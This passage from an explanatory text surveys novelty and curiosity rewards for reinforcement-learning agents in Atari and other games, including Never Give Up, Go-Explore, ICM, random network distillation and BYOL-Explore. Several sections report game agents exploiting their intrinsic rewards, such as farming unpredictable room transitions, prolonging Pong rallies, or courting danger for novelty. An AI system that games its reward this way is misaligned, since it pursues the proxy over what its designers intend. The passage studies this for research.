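As lifetime novelty runs out, the agent turns to the extrinsic reward, which is useful when the designer ultimately cares about the score. But the bonus also fades along the route to places that the agent has not finished exploring. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem *detachment* and illustrate it with an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent explores half of the western maze, then happens to enter the eastern one and explores all of it. It could still earn plenty of reward in the unexplored half of the western maze, but it no longer earns any on the path there.

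An agent with a perfect table of values would not have this problem, because the value of the unexplored squares would spread back along the path to the entrance. But millions of steps of training in the eastern maze may overwrite what a neural network learned about the western one, and the agent would then have to find its way back by luck.

Episodic novelty restores the reward along the path at the start of each episode. Its weakness is that it treats a room the agent has visited in a thousand earlier episodes like one it has never seen. Never Give Up, the agent that Badia and colleagues tested in the maze, therefore multiplies the two kinds of novelty:

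i = E × min(max(m, 1), 5)

E is the episodic novelty, roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar screens in the agent's memory of the current episode. An identical screen adds 1 to n, and one at a typical distance adds about a thousandth. The multiplier m measures lifetime novelty using random network distillation. It equals 1 for a screen of average unfamiliarity and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that, so a screen two standard deviations above average earns triple the episodic reward. The formula raises any m below 1 to 1, so a thoroughly familiar screen with an m of 0.4 still earns the full episodic reward. Lifetime novelty can increase the reward up to fivefold.

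*ELEMENT* (2024) also combines lifetime and episodic rewards but defines them differently. The lifetime reward is a state's distance from the most similar states in memory, and the episodic reward is the average variety of the episodes in which the state occurs.

### Many policies with different bonuses

The drawback of a reward that never fades is that the agent never stops pursuing it. Never Give Up addresses this by training 32 policies in one network. Each policy has its own β, from 0 for a policy trained only on the score to 0.3 for the most exploratory. The score-only policy can use what the network has learned while exploring.

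The table compares each agent's score after 35 billion frames, averaged over three training runs. All the agents use the same base algorithm.

| Game | Average human | No novelty | Lifetime novelty only | Both kinds, one policy | Both kinds, 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,800 | 2,300 | 10,400 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall | 6,500 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,600 | 32,500 | 19,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
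| Pong | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.7 | −9.4 | 19.6 |

Episodic novelty made the greatest difference in Pitfall, a jungle game with 255 rooms and only 32 treasures. Never Give Up was the first agent to score there without human demonstrations or other special help. It explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 of them before its first reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, lifetime novelty alone did just as well. The agent also needs a policy that ignores novelty. In Pong, which the base algorithm plays almost perfectly, the single policy lost badly because it always pursued some novelty.

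Removing lifetime novelty from the single-policy agent raised its Pitfall score to 15,200, although the results varied widely between runs. Badia and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many rooms in Pitfall look alike, so a new one earns little extra reward. The screen also shows a timer, which makes old rooms look new. And lifetime novelty may encourage the agent to linger near Pitfall's many dangers.

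Never Give Up spends equal time on all 32 policies, though some games need far more exploration than others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) adds a program that chooses a policy at the start of each episode. Each policy combines a value of β with a discount factor γ. The program favours policies that have earned high game scores in recent episodes, but it also explores by counting how often it has tried each policy and giving a bonus to those it has seldom tried.

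Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames. The last was Skiing, which took 78 billion frames and needed a very high discount factor γ because its penalties come late. In some games, including Gravitar and James Bond, the agent began with exploratory policies and later shifted to ones focused on the score.

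Novelty explains only part of this result. A simpler agent that had no novelty reward and chose only among discount factors beat the benchmark on 54 games. Ecoffet and colleagues also object that the test conditions were easier than the standard ones, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one the agent just chose. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent that kept the novelty reward from Never Give Up.

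Badia and colleagues also built a game in which seeking novelty conflicts with the task. A coin is somewhere in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, and picking it up earns 1 point and ends the episode. The score-only policy should walk straight to the coin, while the best exploratory policy avoids it and visits the other squares. If each new square earns 0.3, for example, four squares are worth more than the coin. The Atari game Surround is similar because trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start, while wandering leads to new positions. Never Give Up played Surround about as badly as a random player. Agent57 played it almost perfectly after the researchers gave the score and the novelty reward separate value networks, so that large novelty values no longer interfered with small score values.

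### Reward at the edge of the explored region

NovelD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, pays for crossing from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns

i = max[novelty(s′) − α × novelty(s), 0] if this is its first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise

Novelty here means lifetime novelty, again measured by random network distillation, and α is a constant. Suppose the hero walks through five rooms with novelties of 1, 1, 1, 10 and 10. An ordinary novelty reward is positive in all five. With α at 1, NovelD gives a reward of 9 for the step from the third room to the fourth and nothing for the other steps. The total reward for a long walk through slightly unfamiliar rooms can therefore never exceed the reward for a single step from familiar rooms into unfamiliar ones. In experiments α worked best at 0.5, which also leaves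 some reward for going further into new territory.

Restricting the reward to first visits stops the agent from stepping back and forth across the edge to collect it repeatedly. When Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction, performance dropped.

One test of whether NovelD spreads exploration more evenly used a small world with four corridors, 40, 10, 30 and 10 squares long, and no reward except novelty. With an ordinary count bonus, the agent made on average 66,000 visits to the first corridor and 8,000 to the second. With random network distillation, it made 70,000 visits to the second corridor and only about 200 each to the first and third. With NovelD, visits to the four corridors ranged from 23,000 to 31,000. The results for the count bonus and random network distillation also differed greatly between runs, which suggests that those agents settled on whichever corridor they happened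 to try early.

In MiniGrid, NovelD solved every static task within 120 million steps, including mazes where the agent had to move a ball away from a locked door and find the key in a box. The other methods failed on about half of these tasks. NovelD uses random network distillation (RND) to measure novelty, but it scored higher than RND alone in Montezuma's Revenge, with about 10,000 points against 6,700 after two billion frames. It also did better than RND on several NetHack tasks, though neither agent found the Oracle.

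### Going back before exploring

NovelD still relies on the agent to find its own way to the edge. Most agents mix in random actions, which they need to discover anything beyond the edge, but these actions also make the edge harder to reach. If the way there takes 100 exact moves and each move has a 5 percent chance of being a random mistake, the agent reaches the edge in only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of its attempts. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem *derailment*.

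Go-Explore separates the two activities. It keeps an archive with one entry for each cell it has discovered, along with the best route there. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, in Atari with 100 mostly repeated random actions.
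4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

Places stay in the archive, so the program can always return to the western maze. The agent earns no reward for novelty, which only determines where the search continues.

In the main version, Go-Explore returns to a cell by reloading a saved state of the game. This produces fixed sequences of actions, which would fail if anything in the game changed. In a second phase, a network therefore learns from these sequences as if they were human demonstrations, while the game randomly repeats some of the network's actions.

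The 2020 version averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 in Pitfall, compared with earlier bests of 11,618 and 0 under the same test conditions. When cells were based on the explorer's position, room, level and keys instead of a shrunken picture, the average in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall, where the cells recorded only position and room, it rose to 102,571 out of a possible 112,000. The search method was almost the same with both kinds of cell, so most of the gain came from a better definition of which states count as the same.

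A robot experiment compared Go-Explore's archive with a count bonus. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with no reward until it succeeded. Go-Explore quickly found solutions for all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells trained for a billion frames, 50 times as long, but never earned a reward. It did not learn to grasp the object reliably, so it could not reach most cells.

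This comparison favours Go-Explore somewhat, because reloading a saved state always returns the agent there without its having to play. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that has to play its way back, using a policy trained to follow the stored route. With the more detailed cells, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, far below the version with reloading but well above the average human. The archive is therefore useful even without reloading.

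### Novel behaviour when the score misleads

*Novelty search* looks for new ways of playing, whereas the methods so far look for new states. It summarises each policy's behaviour over an episode in a few numbers, such as the player's final position, and stores these summaries in an archive. A policy's novelty is the average distance between its summary and the most similar ones in the archive. Pure novelty search does not use the game score.

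Rewarding novelty can help when following the score leads into a dead end. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined novelty search with an evolution strategy, the kind of training that produced the enemy-baiting Q*bert player. Their clearest test used a simulated humanoid that earned reward for the distance it travelled forward. A three-walled enclosure stood a short way ahead, with its open side facing the start. Walking into it raised the reward at first, but the humanoid had to go back and walk round it to get any further.

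The evolution strategy that followed only the reward got stuck in the enclosure in every run. Pure novelty search avoided the enclosure, because ending up there again was no longer new, but it made slow progress because its objective didn't favor moving forward. Giving equal weight to reward and novelty worked better than either alone. The best version began with reward only, gave novelty more weight whenever progress stalled, and shifted back once the reward rose again. It entered the enclosure, as the reward-only agent did, but then escaped.

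Without the enclosure, however, the reward-only strategy did better than both pure novelty search and the equal mixture, while the adjustable version roughly matched it. Novelty thus hurt performance when the reward was a good guide. It was still a surprisingly good substitute, since humanoids trained on novelty alone consistently learned to walk. This is largely because the summary of behaviour recorded where the humanoid ended up, and it had to walk to end up anywhere new. A summary based on the final position of its arms would not have encouraged walking in this way.

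### Game mechanics and program code

In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) used novelty to find out how unfamiliar Game Boy games work. They trained agents without any reward from the games. An agent earned more reward the more its current screen differed from the most similar one in its memory, and some agents also earned reward for new text. Because the memory was emptied at the start of each episode, each agent tended to settle on one rewarding sequence, such as walking into a new area. To find other sequences, the researchers trained further generations of agents whose memory already contained everything earlier generations had seen.

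The search regularly found mechanics specific to each game. In Bomberman, agents learned to place bombs, and in Pokémon they found specific attacks. A language model then analyzed the most surprising sequences and wrote a guide for another agent that carried out short tasks. The guides raised that agent's success rate from 72 to 88 percent in Bomberman Pocket but lowered it in several other games, and the average rose only from 40.7 to 41.5 percent.

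Ashok and colleagues state that novelty alone cannot complete these games. Their experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because each episode of exploration lasted at most 30 button presses. It does show a large gap between finding new things and completing a game. An agent can discover that bombs explode without learning when to use one, and a novelty reward gives it no reason to use a bomb well the second time.

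Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, measure novelty by which parts of a program's code have run, rather than from pictures. They worked with web applications instead of games. Their agent earns 1 when an action runs a piece of code that has not run before, and 0 otherwise. They insist that nothing the agent has already visited should count as new again, because it could then collect reward by cycling through a few states. The record therefore carries over when the application restarts.

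Tian and colleagues keep a permanent record of what the agent has seen, whereas in Never Give Up and GameBoyWorlds old states become new again in each episode. A permanent record closes the loophole, but it also removes the reward from every path the agent has already taken, which is how detachment begins. To get around this, they first have a large language model explore the applications, then train their own model to imitate it. They keep each episode up to the last rewarded action, including the steps that earned nothing, so the model learns the route as well as the discovery at its end.

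In ten applications not used in its training, the model triggered new code in an average of 20.7 of 50 steps. Two other models of similar size averaged 8.4 and 5.9, and a larger commercial model with access to its full history averaged 20.9.

Rewarding the agent for running new code also solves the problem of the clock, since a ticking clock runs the same few lines repeatedly. In many games, however, this reward would be too coarse. The code that draws the first room of a dungeon usually draws the fiftieth as well, so the agent would be rewarded for entering the first room but not the others.

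## Curiosity as prediction error about the game's dynamics

A count bonus requires someone to decide which states to treat as the same. *Curiosity* methods instead train a model to predict what the game will show next, and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. The model has had little training on unfamiliar places, so its errors there are large. As it learns, the errors shrink and the agent has to look elsewhere for reward. Schmidhuber's 1990 agents earned reward this way, and since 2017 several groups have tested the method in games that the agent plays from the screen image.

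### The reward formula

At each step the agent sees an observation x, takes an action a and sees the next observation x′. A network φ converts each observation into a list of numbers called *features*. A second network f, the *forward model*, predicts the next features from the present ones and the action. The reward is the squared error of this prediction:

i = ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²

The reward is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. Suppose the hero opens a door for the first time. The model predicts features of 1, 2 and 1, but the new room's features are 1, 0 and 4. The reward is 0² + 2² + 3² = 13. After several visits the model predicts 1, 0.5 and 3.5, and opening the same door earns only 0.5.

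*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from a more general definition of the reward, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. An event assigned a probability of 1 gives no reward, and one assigned a probability near zero gives a large reward. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centered on its best guess, this reward equals the squared error, apart from a constant and a scaling factor.

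A reward based on prediction error can be lower or higher than one based on visit counts. The agent earns almost nothing for entering a new room that looks as the model predicted, but it can keep earning reward for a complicated event after hundreds of encounters if the model is slow to learn it.

### The choice of features and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The simplest features are the pixels themselves, but they can trap the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so the agent can keep earning reward by watching the tree. They divide the changes an agent sees into those it controls, those it cannot control but that affect it (such as another driver's car), and those it cannot control and that do not affect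 it (such as the leaves). Good features should reflect the first two and leave out the third.

Their method, the *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (ICM), learns such features by training an *inverse model* to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The features come to include the hero's position, which shows which way the agent moved, but not the leaves. The forward model then predicts these features for the next observation, and its error is the reward. Never Give Up later used the same kind of training to ignore the changing colours of its maze walls.

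The inverse model also rules out the useless solution of assigning the same features to every screen. If the features only had to be easy to predict, the network could do this and reduce the error to zero everywhere.

Training features to predict the agent's action is better at removing irrelevant motion, such as moving leaves, than at keeping things that matter but are outside the agent's control, such as a car. A monster across the room may soon kill the hero, but the features may leave it out because its movements don't help predict which button the agent just pressed. Burda and colleagues raise this concern when they compare possible features. They look for features that keep the important information, are compact, and stay the same during training, since a reward that keeps changing is harder to learn from.

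| Features | Keep the important information | Compact | Stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output of an untrained random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics, as in ICM | Maybe | Yes | No |

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze built from the shooting game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing before that. From the farthest starting room, the shortest route took about 350 steps. A standard agent without curiosity never found the vest, and neither did one whose forward model predicted pixels. Each agent had only three runs, and the agent with ICM mastered the task in two of them.

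In an easier version, where the best route took 270 steps, the researchers replaced 40 percent of the picture with white noise. The agent with ICM still achieved a perfect score, but the agent that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. The researchers also tried using random numbers as the bonus. None of the resulting agents reached the vest, so a fluctuating reward alone does not explain ICM's success.

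They also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It learned to cross more than 30 percent of the first level, dodging and killing enemies. A pit 38 percent of the way through stopped it from getting much further, because jumping across requires an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent never saw what lay beyond the pit, so it had not learned any reason to cross.

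The curiosity reward can also run out when an agent gets stuck. When Pathak and colleagues tested the agent trained on Level 1 in Level 3 without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After further training on Level 3 with curiosity alone, the distance fell to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and its model already predicted everything before that point well, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

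### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues tested what agents could learn from curiosity alone, with no score and no signal that an episode had ended. The tests covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent controlled both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes.

The researchers removed the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal how to play. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will reach a high score without any curiosity. Without the signal, death is an ordinary event that returns the agent to the start of the game. The agent's model predicts the start well because the agent has seen it many times, so the agent gets little reward there. It therefore learns to stay alive as long as its current surroundings are harder to predict than the start.

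Curious agents scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70 percent when they used random features. For most of training, the shares were about 71 and 67 percent. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored nearly as high as agents trained on the score itself. In others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random play, and in a few they seemed almost to minimise the score.

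In Breakout, curiosity can lead an agent to score points. Each broken brick makes the pattern on the screen more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore has to keep hitting the ball. In Super Mario Bros., new areas are unpredictable. After much longer training than in the 2017 experiment, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

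In other games, the agent's behaviour only partly matched the aim. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a summary for a wider audience, describes an agent that tried to prolong games of Pong against the computer instead of winning them. When the agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator stopped responding and cycled through background colours. In Bowling, the curious agent outscored agents trained on the clipped score, but probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, which rewarded the agent for bowling well.

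Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so often in games because good designers lead players through a series of new challenges, so progress and surprise tend to go together. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. One test would be to compare commercial games with environments that nobody designed to be entertaining. If the explanation is right, success in games is weaker evidence of how well curiosity would work elsewhere.

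Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere. Random features did surprisingly well, and inverse-dynamics features beat them in only 55 percent of the Atari games. However, when the researchers moved an agent trained on one Mario level to another with a different colour scheme, only the inverse-dynamics features helped it learn the new level.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose the dungeon contains a television showing static. The model cannot predict the next picture however long it trains, so its error stays high and the agent can keep earning reward indefinitely by watching the television. This thought experiment gives the *noisy-TV problem* its name.

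The problem remains even with the best possible model. Suppose one feature becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent earns 0.25 per step indefinitely. With γ at 0.99, these rewards are worth 25, almost twice as much as the first opening of the door in the earlier example. The television also keeps producing its reward after the door's has faded. A predictable event can have the same effect if the agent cannot see the information needed to predict it or if the model is too simple to learn it.

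Burda and colleagues did not see randomness distract curious agents in their games, so they tested for it in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, whereas curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents did learn to reach the reward consistently after long enough training.

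Inverse-dynamics features ignored the white noise in Doom but did not protect the agent here, probably because the agent controlled the television. A change of channel is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to encode the change, and the forward model then has to predict which channel will appear. An agent that can cause random events can keep earning curiosity reward without making progress.

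*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that was rewarded for errors in predicting the game's dynamics and kept going back and forth between two rooms. The game itself is almost entirely deterministic, but the agent was trained with *sticky actions*, the standard test condition in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. When the explorer stands at the edge of a room, one more step may or may not take it across, and the two outcomes produce completely different screens. The model can't reliably predict which will appear, so the agent gets a large reward at every attempt. Similar behaviour emerged in Private Eye and Pitfall.

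Researchers introduced sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, to stop agents from memorising fixed sequences of moves. This randomness also created the noisy-TV problem for curious agents, because they could keep earning reward from outcomes they could not learn to predict.

### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND), the method that this paper introduces, still uses prediction error but gives the model something else to predict. It works as follows:

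1. Create a *target network* with random weights and never train it. It converts any screen into a list of numbers.
2. Create a second network, the *predictor*, and train it on the screens the agent visits to produce the same numbers as the target.
3. For each new screen x′, compute the target's output h(x′) and the predictor's output g(x′), and reward the agent with the squared difference: i = ‖g(x′) − h(x′)‖².

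The reward relies on a network usually making smaller errors on examples that resemble its training data, even though the target's outputs have no meaning in themselves. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased. The reward would be useless if the predictor learned to match the target on every possible image, but ordinary training did not produce such a predictor.

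Prediction errors can come from too little experience, random outcomes, missing information or a model that is too simple, or training that fails to find the best predictor. Only errors from too little experience indicate novelty. RND removes the randomness by predicting the output of a fixed target function on a screen the agent has already observed. At the edge of the room in Montezuma's Revenge, a forward model has to predict which room will appear. RND makes its prediction after the room has appeared, so if both rooms are familiar, the error is small whichever one it is. RND also avoids errors from missing information or an overly simple model, because the screen contains everything needed to compute the target's output and a predictor with the same design as the target can reproduce it.

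RND is only partly immune to the noisy-TV problem, although OpenAI's summary calls it immune. It does not reward uncertainty about which familiar screen will come next, but an agent can still earn reward by watching a television that keeps showing pictures unlike any before. In Badia and colleagues' maze with randomly coloured walls, an agent with RND did not explore. Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, which is improvement in the model, instead of the model's error. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, an agent rewarded this way began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

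RND also does not predict the game's dynamics. Its bonus is closer to a visit count than to ICM's bonus, which is why many later agents use it to measure lifetime novelty.

### Why the novelty return continues past death

An agent that learns from both score and novelty has to estimate the future value of each. Burda and colleagues gave their network two value estimates and added them together:

V = V_E + V_I

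V_E is the expected return from the score, and V_I is the expected return from novelty. Separating them lets the designer treat the two kinds of reward differently. In the main experiments, the discount factor was 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty. The return from the score stopped at the end of the game, while the return from novelty continued into the next one.

The researchers explain the second difference with the example of Alice, a player trying a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay familiar parts of the game. An agent whose return drops to zero at death would treat failure as far worse, and might never try the manoeuvre.

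Suppose the manoeuvre succeeds 30 percent of the time and otherwise kills the hero. The future novelty return is 50 from the secret room, 20 if the hero stays where it is, and 10 from the start of a new game. If the novelty return ends at death, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the hero should stay. If the return continues into the new game, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22, so the hero should try.

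Applying the same rule to the score would be dangerous, because an agent could repeatedly collect points near the start, die on purpose and collect them again. Novelty rewards are less exploitable in this way because they shrink with repetition. According to OpenAI, a bug let the score's return continue past death, and the team noticed it only because the value estimates rose and fell in a suspiciously regular pattern.

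Agents trained on novelty alone found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when the novelty return continued past death. When the researchers also rewarded the score, continuing the novelty return still led to more rooms but made little difference to the points. Splitting the value estimate in two did not help by itself, and a single estimate did slightly better when both returns stopped at death. The discount factors mattered more. Raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but then raising the one for novelty too made it worse.

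### Results in six games

Burda and colleagues compared PPO agents trained with RND, with a bonus for errors in predicting the game's dynamics, and with no bonus. They trained each agent for about two billion frames. The table gives each agent's average score at the end of training.

| Game | No bonus | Dynamics error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
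| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND greatly improved scores in three of the six games. It made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and no agent found any treasure in Pitfall. A bonus did the clearest harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent rewarded for dynamics error kept crossing between two rooms and scored less than a sixth as much as the agent without a bonus. But in Venture, even that bonus was enough for the agent to beat the average human.

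The agent without a bonus did better in Montezuma's Revenge than the game's reputation suggests. Even a random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, so an agent with enough experience can learn to leave the first room. The agent needed the bonus to get much further.

Even the agents that received no score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. In the setting that led to the most exploration, four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700 points, because finding new rooms requires picking up keys and opening doors, which earn points. They did not score this highly all the time, since an agent rewarded only for novelty has no reason to repeat a discovery.

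With the score included, the best agent often found 22 rooms. One long run found all 24, completed the level once and reached 17,500 points.

### Playing with danger

Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall.

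Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. A hero can stand safely in a corner for thousands of steps, and the predictor soon learns that scene. A jump over a skull lasts only a moment and often ends in death, so the predictor has far fewer examples to train on. The record of one episode supports this explanation, since many of the peaks in the novelty reward came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object.

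The novelty return may add to the effect because it continues past death. An agent that makes a fatal jump loses only the difference between the novelty ahead of it and the novelty available from the starting point. Once the agent has explored everything it can reach, that difference may be small. The score still gives it a reason to stay alive, but a weak one if it has already collected all the points it expects to get.

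Rewarding novelty can therefore lead to risk-taking too, though for a different reason than rewarding score. In NetHack, the score-trained agent accepted danger to earn points on deeper levels, while the RND agent could earn reward from the dangerous situation itself. This need not contradict the finding that curious agents avoid death in Breakout. Early in training, staying alive leads to unfamiliar screens, while dying returns the agent to familiar ones. Later, the safe parts of the game are familiar too, and dangerous situations may be the most novel ones left.

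The evidence for this is weaker than for the scores. Burda and colleagues noticed the behaviour by watching their agents, but did not measure how often the agents did it or how many lives they lost by doing it. They also did not test whether it would disappear if the novelty return ended at death.

### Saving keys for the last doors

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but opening a door uses up the key. The final room lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening those would earn points immediately.

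RND rarely leads the agent to save keys. Saving a key loses points now, so it would have to bring enough novelty later to make up for them. With a novelty discount factor of 0.99, a new room 1,000 steps ahead is worth only about 0.00004 of its undiscounted novelty reward. The agent also has no experience of the final room until it gets there by luck, so its value estimates give it little reason to save keys.

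Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles *local exploration*, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object, but not *global exploration*, which requires coordinated decisions over a long time. Simply raising the novelty discount factor is unlikely to solve the problem, because doing so made the combined agent worse.

### BYOL-Explore and the present standing of Montezuma's Revenge

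RND's random features never improve. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) returned to predicting the future, but with features that the agent learns as it plays. Its network summarises what the agent has seen so far and predicts the features of the next eight screens from the actions the agent takes. The prediction targets come from a copy of the network that changes slowly. At each update, every weight in the copy becomes 99 percent its old value and 1 percent the current network's value. This keeps the targets fairly stable while allowing the features to improve.

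The agent's reward for each screen is the sum of the network's errors across all its earlier predictions of that screen. Errors below the recent average give no reward, so the agent pursues the largest surprises first. As the network learns to predict those, the average falls and smaller errors are rewarded too.

In Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore reached 13,518 points, compared with 4,554 for RND, 300 for ICM and 160 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. These are the highest averages at any point in training, so they overstate final performance if scores later fell. BYOL-Explore beat the average human in eight of ten difficult Atari games. A version trained on longer sequences beat the average human in all ten, although it scored only 5,615 in Montezuma's Revenge. When trained without the game score, BYOL-Explore still found more than 20 rooms there on average, even though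 its return from novelty rewards ended at death.

The learned features were essential to the score in Montezuma's Revenge, which fell to 9 when Guo and colleagues replaced them with fixed random ones. They also tested eight tasks in a three-dimensional world, most of which require the agent to use objects to reach an apple. BYOL-Explore did well on five, while RND and ICM got no reward on most. RND mastered a task that mainly involves navigation. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features encourages an agent to explore places, but not to handle objects or use tools.

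BYOL-Explore still rewards errors in predicting the future, so randomness can still cause problems. Its designers limit their claim to games with fairly deterministic dynamics and leave NetHack for later work. BYOL-Hindsight is a successor meant to cope better with randomness, but Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, judge that both methods remain limited in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, especially when the games include randomness.

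Mhammedi and Cohan think the underlying difficulty is training a policy on a reward that keeps changing. Their method instead uses RND's error to guide a search. The program runs several copies of the game and advances them with short bursts of random actions. When the agent dies in some copies, the program restarts them from the surviving copy with the most points, breaking ties by the highest RND error. If the agent dies in every copy, the program goes back to an earlier state and tries again. A network then learns to play from the routes the search found, starting near the end of a route and working backwards.

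This search found high-scoring routes in about a tenth as many steps as standard novelty rewards needed. The trained networks then achieved by far the best results to date in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. But like the main version of Go-Explore, the search has to reload saved states, which an ordinary player cannot do.

Montezuma's Revenge is still hard for an agent that learns from a single copy of the game, without reloading. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents such an agent, called Wayfarer. It learns a set of skills, each rewarded for raising or lowering a slowly changing feature of the game. Some of these features, such as a countdown timer, are outside the agent's control, so Wayfarer uses an inverse model, much as ICM does, to favour features that the agent can influence.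 After 200 million frames, Wayfarer had outscored Rainbow, DreamerV3 and another strong Atari agent in Montezuma's Revenge, but it did no better than the human reference player. None of the four agents scored above zero in Pitfall. RND had beaten the average human in Montezuma's Revenge eight years earlier, but it used about ten times as many frames and ran 128 copies of the game at once.

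## Rewards for information gained and for control

A prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for outcomes its model predicts poorly, even if no model could predict them. A designer can instead reward improvement in the model, information about something unknown, or influence over what happens next. These rewards are easy to confuse with prediction error and with each other.

### A machine with a random display and a hidden switch

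Suppose a room in the dungeon contains a machine with a red button and a blue button on the front. Pressing a button lights up a random digit from 0 to 3 in that button's colour. A small window at the back shows a switch, which is either up or down. A coin toss set the switch before training began, and nothing can move it. The agent knows everything about the machine except the switch's position.

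*Surprise* is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to what it saw. The four digits are equally likely, so every press gives 2 bits of surprise, no matter how many times the agent has pressed before. The first look at the switch gives 1 bit, and later looks give none.

*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about something it does not know:

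information gain = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)]

Here q(w) is the probability the agent assigned to a possibility w before the observation, p(w) is the probability it assigns afterwards, and the sum runs over all possibilities. Before looking, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each position of the switch. If it sees that the switch is up, the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If a dirty window leaves the agent only 90 percent sure, the gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Seeing a digit on the display gives a gain of 0 bits, because the digit is unrelated to the switch.

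*Learning progress* is the improvement in the agent's predictive model. After one look, an ideal model's surprise at the view through the window falls from 1 bit to 0, so its learning progress equals the information gain. A neural network may need many looks and make only a little progress with each.

*Empowerment* is the amount of influence the agent's actions can have on what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, borrowing from the theory of communication. They treated the world as a channel that carries messages from the agent's actions to its own later observations, and measured how many bits could get through:

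empowerment = maximum of I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

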